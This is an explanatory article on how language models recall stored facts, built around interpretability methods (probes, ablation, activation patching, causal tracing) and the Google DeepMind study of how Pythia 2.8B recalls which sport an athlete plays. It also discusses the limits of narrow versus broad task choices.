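# Factual Recall in Language Models: What One Narrow Circuit Shows About Stored Knowledge

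## How a language model completes a factual sentence

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a reasonably large model ranks "basketball" as the most probable next word. That word doesn't appear in the prompt, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers call this factual recall. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find the steps that produce the answer, often by studying one kind of fact in one model in great detail. A 2023 Google DeepMind study, for instance, traced how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays.

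### From words to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of at least fifty thousand entries. The Jordan prompt becomes eight tokens: "Fact", ":", "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport" and "of". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, in a table. At this stage, the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

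Each position keeps a running vector from the first layer to the last, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as the shared channel through which all components exchange information. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a standard layer does two things in turn:

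u = h + Attn(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, Attn(h) for what the attention heads add, u for the result after that addition, MLP(u) for what the MLP layer adds, and h′ for the vectors that the next layer receives. Because layers only add to these vectors, the final vector at a position equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers added there, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

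Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. In the name "Michael Jordan", a head working at "Jordan" computes a weight for that position and each earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head adds to "Jordan" a mixture of transformed vectors from those positions in those proportions. If the weight on "Michael" is 0.9, the head mostly adds information about that token. Information can't move to earlier positions, so the "Michael" position never receives anything about "Jordan". The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the model can have information about the whole name, and research on recall concentrates there.

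The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately:

MLP(u) = W₂ σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂

In this formula, u is the vector at one position. W₁ is a grid of weights with one row for each neuron, and multiplying it by u gives each neuron a score for how well u matches its row. b₁ shifts those scores up or down. σ is a nonlinear function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative scores with zero. W₂ holds one output vector for each neuron, and the neuron adds that vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. b₂ is a constant. Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 neurons in each MLP layer.

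A toy neuron shows how this could store a fact. Suppose u contains a 1 for "first name Michael" and a 1 for "surname Jordan", and the neuron has a weight of 1 on each and a shift of −1.5. Michael Jordan scores 0.5. Michael Smith and Keith Jordan both score −0.5, which σ turns into zero. If the neuron's output vector points in a "plays basketball" direction, the layer adds the sport only when both names are present. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case in which a head brings "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, an MLP layer combines the names and adds stored facts, and a later head carries those facts to the end of the prompt. Beckmann assigns each feature its own neuron only for clarity, and real layers are much less tidy.

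After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by one more grid of weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "basketball" gets 14 and "baseball" gets 11, "basketball" is e³, or about twenty, times as probable. Many experiments track this logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

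### Recall, copying and guessing

Interpretability research usually splits a fact into three parts: an entity (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). Some papers call these the subject, relation and object. A model can supply the right attribute without having recalled it.

A language model that completes a factual sentence may have copied the answer from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tests copying against recall with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that continues with "Google" is copying, and one that continues with "Apple" is recalling the answer from its weights. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, planted false answers in a similar way, such as a sentence placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. They then shifted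 three small models between the two behaviours by adding a vector to the internal activations. Inducing copying took a vector scaled by 3. Restoring recall took one scaled by 30, and worked only at the tokens of the planted answer. The paper's subtitle uses the word "easier" because inducing copying took a smaller vector and depended less on which tokens it was added to. The word does not refer to success rate. In Gemma2-2B, on one set of questions, restored recall peaked at 66% and induced copying at 34%. The same intervention moved the models in both directions, which is good evidence that copying and recall are different processes, so a clean test of recall has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

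Guessing is harder to rule out. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model can answer "Sweden" because its weights hold the birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as guesswork otherwise. To count as exact recall, a confident answer must also be correct, have no surface cue that explains it, and concern an entity with enough Wikipedia page views for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact. To collect answers based only on cues, they asked about invented people, since the model could not have memorised facts about them.

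These distinctions weaken some earlier evidence. Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 prompts that influential work on recall had used and that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, completes correctly. They judged 510 likely to rest on heuristics, and 365 to concern facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. These figures are rough, because the filters miss some cases and detect only that a heuristic was available, not whether the model used it, but they are high enough to make a correct answer poor evidence of recall.

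### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. For example, if the activations were just two numbers, (2.0, 0.5) for Michael Jordan and (0.5, 2.0) for the baseball player George Brett, a probe with weights (1, −1) would score Jordan at 1.5 and Brett at −1.5. A positive score would indicate basketball and a negative score baseball. Real probes use thousands of numbers, so they can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training a second probe on random labels. If the real probe reaches 90% accuracy and the random-label probe reaches 40%, the 50-point gap reflects information in the activations.

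Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. One way to check is to subtract the activation's component along the probe's direction, then run the remaining layers. Jordan's (2.0, 0.5) becomes (1.25, 1.25), which the probe scores at zero. If the model then stops answering "basketball", the removed information probably mattered, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. If it still answers "basketball", the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

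Ablation applies the same idea to whole components. A researcher replaces a component's output and measures how the model's prediction changes. If the logit difference between "basketball" and "baseball" drops from 3.0 to 0.6 when one MLP layer's output is set to zero, ablating that layer has removed 80% of the model's preference for "basketball". The result depends on what replaces the output. A component might contribute 6 to the logit difference for Michael Jordan but 5 for the average prompt, so only 1 is specific to Jordan. Zeroing the component removes all 6, while replacing its output with its average, called mean ablation, removes only the 1.

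Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. For example, the Jordan prompt has a logit difference of 3, and the same prompt about George Brett has a difference of −2. A researcher saves the MLP output at "Jordan" from the first run, then runs the Brett prompt with the saved values in place of the MLP output at "Brett". If the difference rises from −2 to 2, the patch has recovered 4 of the 5 points between the two runs, or 80%, which is evidence that the patched activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. Patching from Brett into Jordan tests whether the original activation was necessary.

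In models with redundant components, a component is often sufficient for an answer without being necessary. If either of two components can supply the sport, inserting one of them restores the answer, but damaging one of them changes nothing. If the model instead needs both, damaging either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not repair it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that neither the measure of sufficiency nor the measure of necessity bounds the other without further assumptions. Real backups tend to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components compensated for about 70% of what an ablation removed, so a component that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3.

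Patching also detects only components whose values differ between the two prompts. Both examples end in "plays the sport of", so a component that responds only to the relation has the same value in both runs, and patching it has no effect. A researcher could find it by keeping Michael Jordan as the subject and changing the relation.

The distinction between recall and guessing matters because the two give different results under this method. Saynova and colleagues used a variant of this method called causal tracing, which adds noise to the entity's name and then restores one activation at a time. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring an activation peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name. For guesswork it peaked in late layers at the end of the prompt, and for heuristics no position was decisive. When they mixed the three in roughly equal parts,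 the average looked like recall, even though about two-thirds of the prompts did not involve recall.

An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) makes the point formally: patching a component is equivalent to patching all the connections that leave it. Path patching changes a single connection. Suppose patching an MLP layer at "Jordan" moves the logit difference by 4.0. Patching only what attention head A receives from that layer moves it by 3.5, and patching only what head B receives moves it by 0.2. Most of the layer's influence then runs through head A. (The separate effects need not sum to 4.0, since components interact.)

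### Circuits and superposition

With enough of these experiments, researchers can propose a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and their connections that carries out a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a small, made-up example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the pair by raising the logit of "Prize".

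To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace the activations of all components outside it and compare the output with the full model's. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the circuit alone reproduces 80% of the behaviour. Some authors call a circuit faithful only if it is necessary as well as sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, which leaves 20–40% to components outside the circuit. A circuit's size also matters, because the whole model is trivially faithful to itself. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%.

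A circuit lists the parts involved but may not explain how each one works. In MLP layers, the main suspected obstacle to explaining this is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature across many of them. For example, three sports can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. An activation of 1 for basketball then also registers as −0.5 on baseball and on football, and a cut-off at zero removes that interference. This works when few features are active at once, which suits facts about people because a text rarely mentions many people at the same token. Superposition would make the layer harder to interpret, since one neuron may help store many unrelated facts. It remains a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are common, but Barez and colleagues cite work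 showing that such neurons can arise even when a model has spare capacity.

These methods give results about particular prompts in a particular model, and the details seem to vary between models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that certain attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B specialise in the competition between recall and copying, but found far less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention layers matter more for recall than MLP layers in Qwen models, the reverse of the pattern in GPT models. Language models store a great many facts, but researchers have carefully traced only a few kinds, and it is unclear how far those findings apply to the rest.

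## Choosing the task: one kind of fact or many

To trace how a model recalls facts, researchers first have to choose which ones to study. They can sample many relations (where a building stands, who owns a company, which instrument a musician played) and look for a pattern that holds on average, or they can study a single relation in far more detail. Two influential studies took the broad approach, and the athlete study started from their account of recall.

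### Sampling many relations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which Saynova and colleagues later used. The method runs the model on the same prompt three times. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle", usually enough to obscure which building the prompt is about. In the third run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activation carried enough information to recover the fact.

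On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from a starting level of 27.0%. Restoring the activation at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The new finding was how much depended on the name's last token so early in the network.

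Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to see which components were responsible. They restored ten layers at a time because restoring one layer's output did almost nothing. At the last name token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, restoring activations in the lowest layers lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference. They therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network add memorised properties to a representation of the entity, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They then tested this by editing the model's weights.

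Causal tracing shows where useful information is, but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement by blocking attention between tokens. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they set the attention weights from the final token, "by", to the entity, "Beats Music", to zero across several neighbouring layers. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Blocking attention to the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach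 the end of the prompt before information about the entity does.

Geva and colleagues examined what the last token of a name holds by the time the information leaves it. They multiplied the activation there by the weight matrix that normally produces the model's final scores, and read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, the quarterback, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although the researchers had asked for no particular attribute. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The share was only 4.1% for the averaged embeddings of the name tokens in GPT-2 XL. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at the last token's position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

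The model must still select one attribute from this collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the name's last token, so attention did more than copy whatever ranked highest there.

Together, these results suggest that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers look up the entity's attributes and add them to the last token of its name. The relation moves to the end of the prompt, where attention heads use it to extract the requested attribute. The measurements behind each step are slightly imperfect. Reading an intermediate activation as if it were a final one is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. Information can also bypass a block by moving between tokens in an earlier layer, which is why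 Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once.

The larger weakness of the broad design is that it averages over quite different cases. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, a prompt about who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. In another, about where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to have been mainly "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a biography. Later sorting by Saynova and colleagues suggests that such cases are common. And if attention extracts the answer in 68.2% of prompts, the average doesn't show what the model does in the remaining third or so.

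### One relation in depth

The Google DeepMind team behind the athlete study instead chose a single relation, the sport an athlete plays, with three possible answers (baseball, basketball and American football). They used 1,500 athletes and one model, Pythia 2.8B, the smallest they found that could do the task competently for many athletes. In their view, "it's often useful to first understand a narrow instance of a phenomenon deeply". They wanted to understand at least one case in which a model uses superposition to recall facts, not to explain factual recall in general.

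Athletes' sports suited that aim. With 1,500 athletes and three sports, each answer has an average of 500 examples, so a researcher can train a probe for "plays basketball" on some of them and test it on the rest. A broad sample may contain only a handful of entities whose answer is "Seattle", far too few for a probe with thousands of weights. Having only three possible answers also lets a researcher treat everything after the lookup as a simple three-way classifier and concentrate on what comes before it.

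The names also matter. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so neither token normally settles the sport. The model has to combine them, as the toy neuron did, and then look up the person. Earlier work had linked this combining to early MLP layers and to heavy use of superposition, so the team expected to find both. They would learn much less about this step from a prompt that the model can answer from "Windows" or "Madame" alone. The last token of an athlete's name often carries some hint of the sport before any layer has processed it, but for most athletes that hint isn't enough to determine the sport.

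*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, makes a more general case for working on this scale. It compares studying small circuits to using microscopes in biology. Olah and colleagues say it is very hard to make reliably true statements about the behaviour of a whole network. Statements about a small circuit are easier to test, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They collected seven kinds of evidence about neurons that detect curves. One came from setting the weights by hand according to their explanation, which produced neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledge that statements about small circuits cover far less than the behaviour of the model, but they hope that enough of them could serve as an "epistemic foundation" for claims about larger systems.

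In language models, the standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a much smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Its close focus also revealed things that nobody was looking for. Some heads copy the right name to the output only after a researcher has ablated the heads that normally do so, and others reliably make the correct answer less likely. An average over many different tasks probably wouldn't have revealed either.

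That study also left a gap that the athlete study was meant to address. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and did not explain the MLP layers, which are central to factual recall. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all those after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### What the choice of athletes leaves out

The team chose the 1,500 athletes from several thousand in Wikidata, a public database, keeping those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They set the threshold that high because filtering on accuracy alone lets lucky guesses through. Suppose the model has never learned the sports of 1,000 athletes and picks one of the three sports at random for each. It will be right about 333 times, and those athletes will pass an accuracy filter. If the model knows the sports of another 1,200, the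 filtered set will have about 1,533 athletes, and 22% of them will be guesses. Having few possible answers makes this worse. With 100 equally likely answers instead of three, only about 10 of the 1,000 would get through.

The 50% threshold removes guesses where the model spreads its probability evenly across the sports, since each sport then gets at most a third. Confident guesses can still pass if they happen to be right. If certain surnames lead the model to put 60% on baseball for 300 athletes it knows nothing about, and half of them play baseball, 150 pass. One way to estimate how common this is would be to take the invented people that Saynova and colleagues used and count how often the model puts more than 50% on one sport.

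The drawback of a strict filter is that it discards facts the model recalls only weakly. The facts in Meng and colleagues' sample had an average probability of 27%, so at most 54% of them could have cleared a 50% threshold. (If more had, those facts alone would have pushed the average above 27%.) Results from the 1,500 athletes therefore describe confident recall, and weaker recall might work differently. The filter also guarantees that the full model scores 100% on the task, which is a convenient baseline for judging a simplified circuit but doesn't measure how well Pythia recalls sports facts in general.

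The prompt was also narrow, since every athlete's sentence followed the same solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The example made the model much better at the task, and golf was a neutral choice because it wasn't one of the three answers. Without an example, the model tends to give "his" or "her" a high probability as the next word. The team guesses that the example just signals that the answer should be a sport and raises the scores of all sports together, without changing the lookup. That sounds plausible, but they kept the example fixed for simplicity, so the experiments on full prompts can't separate how the model recalls a sport from how it responds to that particular example.

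The most awkward problem is that there are far fewer facts than neurons to explain. The team located the lookup in five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, but had only 1,500 facts to study them with. A probe that reads 50,000 activations could fit almost any assignment of sports to 1,500 athletes. Likewise, an explanation of what the neurons do might match every athlete in the data and still be wrong, and testing it on held-out athletes only partly guards against this.

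The ratio also makes superposition harder to demonstrate. If each athlete had their own neuron, all 1,500 would take up just 3% of the neurons in the five layers, so these facts alone don't force the model to compress them. The pressure to compress comes from everything else the same neurons have to store, which a dataset of athletes leaves out.

### The streetlight objection

Several critics worry about why researchers choose the tasks they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If researchers deliberately choose simple tasks, their successes can mislead people about how hard it is to interpret a model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that the field's narrow scope may produce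 "cherry-picked" achievements.

Researchers often say openly that they chose a task for convenience. Wang and colleagues say they picked theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. A person can write that down without examining the model, which gives the investigator a very good first hypothesis. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the same task because it "has the right shape". GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and some wrong, the answer is a single token, the templates are easy to vary, and there is an existing literature to compare with. These are sensible reasons for choosing a task, but they don't make it typical of what language models do. If researchers keep choosing the same few tasks for these reasons, the field will learn a great deal about those tasks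 in particular.

Even defenders of interpretability accept part of this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that deep causal theories are useful in science and engineering, but it also urges researchers to analyse problems that really matter, "rather than choosing only toy problems", which leaves room for some toy problems. Sharkey and colleagues themselves make a case for narrow study by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology. Biologists learned much of what they know about genes from a few species such as fruit flies, chosen largely because they are easy to keep and breed. That worked because flies share many biological mechanisms with other animals. The critics doubt that a well-studied circuit shares its mechanisms with the rest of the model, so the analogy explains why narrow work could be valuable without showing that it is.

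The objection applies less to the athlete study than to most others. A task can be easy because experiments on it are simple to run and score, or because the mechanism behind it is simple. Recalling athletes' sports is easy only in the first sense. No short rule connects "Tim Duncan" to basketball, and the team chose the task because they expected the mechanism to be messy. They largely failed to explain how individual neurons carry out the lookup.

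Readers usually can't tell how many tasks a team tried before choosing the one it published. If a team tries ten and publishes the one with the clearest circuit, careful checks of that circuit won't reveal the other nine. Reporting the abandoned tasks would help more than any further test of the published one.

Even a narrow task may involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that prompts within one human-defined task can rely on different mechanisms, which standard methods may merge into a single circuit. That circuit may only partly capture mechanisms that only a few prompts use. For example, a model might recognise one athlete from an unusual surname and another only from the full name. Such differences can remain when a task is limited to one relation, so the narrow design reduces the averaging problem but does not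 eliminate it.

### What one case can establish

A single well-studied case can show that something exists. If a model recalls athletes' sports by building up attributes at the last token of the name, then at least one language model recalls at least one kind of fact that way. The DeepMind team set out to make this kind of claim about superposition. The choice of task hardly matters for such a claim, because one example is enough however the researcher found it, but the evidence about that example still has to be good. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three findings that researchers tend to conflate: that information is present in an activation, that the model uses it, and what operation a component performs on it. Probing can show that the information is present, and patching can show that the model uses it, but working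 out what an MLP layer does with the name takes experiments on which rival explanations predict different results.

One case can also refute a universal claim. Choe and colleagues found that attention matters more than MLP layers at the last token of the name in Qwen models, which refutes the claim that MLP layers matter more there in every transformer. Similarly, the extra heads that Wang and colleagues discovered refute the assumption that a component that does nothing in the intact model will also do nothing after an ablation. A failed search is weaker evidence. If a team doesn't find a neuron that represents Michael Jordan, the neuron may be absent, or the method may have missed it.

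One case cannot show how common a mechanism is. If a team picked a relation at random and found the three-step picture, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the picture holds for at least 5% of relations, because if the true share were 5%, the team would still have had a 5% chance of this result. Ten random relations that all fit would raise that lower limit to 74%, and twenty to 86%. The 1,500 athletes are good evidence about other athletes whom the model recalls confidently, but they all share one relation, so they count as a single sample for the question of how many relations work this way. The researchers also chose that relation for its convenience, not at random, so their result does not support even the 5% limit.

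Broad studies do better on this question, but not by as much as their size suggests. Geva and colleagues' 68.2% estimates how often the right token ranked first in at least one attention layer, which is a fairly shallow measure, and it covers only correct answers to one dataset's prompts in GPT-2 XL. The athlete study gives much more detail about what happens inside the model on each prompt, but it doesn't cover other relations. The DeepMind team describe their work as a complement to Geva and colleagues' broader approach. That seems right, because when a detailed study of one relation agrees with a rough survey of many, each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

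The same limit applies to models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, points out that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at one point in training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it would appear in the next size up, or in the same model trained from a different random start. Olah and colleagues suspected early on that similar circuits form across networks, but acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They drew an analogy to biology, where it might make sense to study only a few important species if every species had completely different parts inside its cells.

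A single case therefore supplies only hypotheses about other cases. The DeepMind team conjectured that models use similar mechanisms to recall other kinds of fact, but noted that they hadn't focused on the question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model should hold in another, so how far to trust such a conjecture before anyone tests it is mostly a matter of judgment.

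Whether a hypothesis applies beyond one model depends a good deal on how it is worded. "Attention head 20 in layer 16 extracts the sport" is a statement about Pythia 2.8B, and there is no particular reason to expect head 20 in another model's layer 16 to do the same job. "The model gathers a name at its last token and looks up the attributes there" can be tested on any transformer and any relation whose entities have names. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. If recall is like that, the second statement is much more likely than the first to hold in another model.

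## Tracing one circuit: how Pythia recalls athletes' sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), the main write-up of Google DeepMind's athlete study, reports that the account by Geva and colleagues mostly holds for athletes. It treats token concatenation as a separate first step, in which attention gathers the tokens of a name at the position of its last token. The model then looks up the athlete's attributes and extracts the sport. The team traced these steps backwards from the answer. At each stage they replaced part of the model with something simpler and counted how many athletes the model still matched to the right sport.

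Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, with 32 attention heads in each. The label L16H20 means head 20 in layer 16.

### Finding the heads that write the answer

The team first looked for the components at the final token, "of", that contribute directly to the scores of the three sports. They used path patching, with replacement values from athletes in other sports. For the basketball player Tim Duncan, they might take one component's output from the George Brett prompt, feed it only into the final score computation, and measure the change in the logit difference between basketball and baseball. Anything that raises all three scores equally leaves this difference unchanged.

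Only a few components had much effect, and Google DeepMind concentrated on six attention heads, of which L16H20 was the most important. From "of", these heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they tended to attend to the start of the prompt or to the line break after the golf example, where heads often rest when they have nothing to copy. The heads' outputs favoured the right sport without any further processing, so the sport had to be present already at the position they were reading from. (This picture is approximate, since some heads also put weight on words such as "plays" and "sport".)

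auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, a later reconstruction of the circuit in code, lists the other five heads as L21H9, L22H17, L22H15, L17H30 and L19H24. Some of them specialise. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players. The team did not investigate what sets those baseball players apart.

They then went back one step and patched the components that supply these heads with information at the name's last token. For the other five heads, much of the effect came from L16H20 again. Besides copying the sport from the name straight into the output at "of", this head operates at the name's last token. There it mostly attends to that same position and writes the sport back into the residual stream, where the later heads pick it up. L16H20's own input at that token came mostly from earlier MLP layers.

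### A probe made from the model's own weights

These results suggested that a single linear formula could replace everything the model does from layer 16 onwards. Apart from its attention weights, a head only applies a fixed linear map to what it reads. If L16H20 gives all its weight to the name's last token, everything after that point is linear, apart from layer normalisation. The head's direct contribution to the score of sport s is then

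score(s) = u_s · W_O W_V (h − h̄)

Here h is the vector at the name's last token, and h̄ is its average across athletes. W_V and W_O are the weights the head uses to read and write, and u_s holds the model's output weights for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". Multiplying u_s, W_O and W_V gives one list of 2,560 weights for each sport. The predicted sport is the one with the highest score.

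The average matters because athletes' vectors have a lot in common. Suppose the typical athlete scores 5.0 for baseball and 3.0 for each of the other sports, while Duncan scores 5.1 for baseball, 4.5 for basketball and 2.9 for football. Baseball is his highest raw score, but subtracting the typical scores leaves 0.1 for baseball, 1.5 for basketball and −0.1 for football, which makes basketball the highest.

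Replacing the later layers with this probe lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%, a difference of about 30 athletes out of 1,500. Part of the loss occurs because the probe always reads the last token of the name, while L16H20 sometimes reads an earlier one. The team suspects that the model can identify some athletes before their names end, for instance after four tokens of a five-token name.

The team didn't fit the probe's weights to the athletes' sports, so the probe largely avoids the overfitting that makes trained probes hard to trust. They did use the same athletes to choose the head, which could inflate the result slightly. But if each of Pythia's 1,024 heads picked randomly among three sports, the best one would probably get only about 37% of 1,500 athletes right.

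For much of the project, the team had used an ordinary trained probe, which also reached good accuracy on held-out athletes by layer 6. They still recommend this method because it is faster. But the probe made from weights shows how the model itself uses the information, and it needs no athletes for training, so all of them can be used in other tests.

The 98% figure measures only how often the correct sport ranks first. The team chose accuracy over the probability of the right answer because they expected the other five heads mainly to strengthen an answer L16H20 had already supplied, making the model more confident without changing its choice. The probe therefore doesn't explain how confident Pythia is.

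### Where the sport becomes readable

The team next applied the probe to earlier layers at the same position. Because layers only add to the residual stream, applying the probe after layer 6 amounts to replacing the outputs of layers 7 to 15 with their averages. Accuracy was about 90% after layer 6 and largely levelled off around layer 8.

This seems to conflict with the patching results, in which MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had large effects on what L16H20 read. The team hypothesizes that these layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have looked up. For example, raising the scores of two sports from 0.5 and 0.2 to 2.0 and 0.8 strengthens the answer without changing which sport scores highest. But this kind of amplification can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rises from about 90% after layer 6 to 98% at layer 16. For roughly 120 athletes, the later layers turn a wrong answer into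 a right one. They may look up something new, or they may lift a weak but correct signal above the noise from other features.

Ending the lookup at layer 6 is therefore partly a matter of convenience. The team say they could have stopped almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15, although the gains start to diminish after about layer 5.

Pythia might look up the sport only because the prompt suggests that it will need one. The golf example could have this effect because it comes before the athlete's name, but the words "plays the sport of" come after the name, and information can't move backwards. To test this, the team gave the model only the athlete's name, preceded by a marker token that Pythia had seen between documents in training. They added the marker because models treat the first token of a text unusually, which makes a two-token prompt hard to study on its own. The probe lost only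 a little accuracy, so Pythia apparently looks up an athlete's sport whenever it reads the name. GPT-J similarly produced football words for Joe Montana without being asked about football.

The team then tested how much this process depends on attention. They again used bare names, but replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. The probe still reached 94% accuracy when they included the MLP layers up to layer 15, and 85% when they stopped at layer 6. Accuracy collapsed when they removed attention in layer 0 or layer 1. The tokens of a name therefore need to exchange information in the first two layers, but hardly at all after that.

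This reduces the lookup to five MLP layers, 2 to 6, working at a single position. How their neurons do it is a separate problem. The boundary between gathering the name and looking up the sport isn't perfectly clean, because many last tokens carry a hint about the sport from the start. The team claims only that most of the improvement on that hint comes after the tokens are combined.

### How the name reaches its last token

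Pythia's layers differ from standard ones in that attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input:

h′ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

In layer 0, the MLP therefore receives only the embedding of the token at its own position, so its output for a given token is always the same. A second table of embeddings could replace it without changing the model's answers. The layer 1 MLP can't use what attention brings in during that layer, which may be one reason it matters little here. When the team replaced the layer 1 MLP's output at the name's last token with an average, accuracy fell from 94% to 90% with the probe after layer 15, and from 85% to 81% with the probe after layer 6.

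That leaves two tables of embeddings and two layers of attention to move their contents around. For athletes with exactly two tokens in their names, the team went one step further. Attention weights normally vary from name to name, but the team froze them at their average values, so that each head simply applied a fixed linear map. The vector entering layer 2 at the last token is then a sum:

x = F(first name) + G(last name) + c

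G(t) = e(t) + m(t)

F(t) = A₀ e(t) + A₁ (e(t) + m(t))

In these formulas, e(t) is the ordinary embedding of token t, and m(t) is the output of the layer 0 MLP for that token. A₀ and A₁ are the combined maps of the heads in layers 0 and 1, weighted by the average attention from the last name to the first name. The constant c comes from the marker at the start. To build the vector for Tim Duncan, the simplified model looks up "Tim" in table F and "Duncan" in table G, then adds the two entries and the constant.

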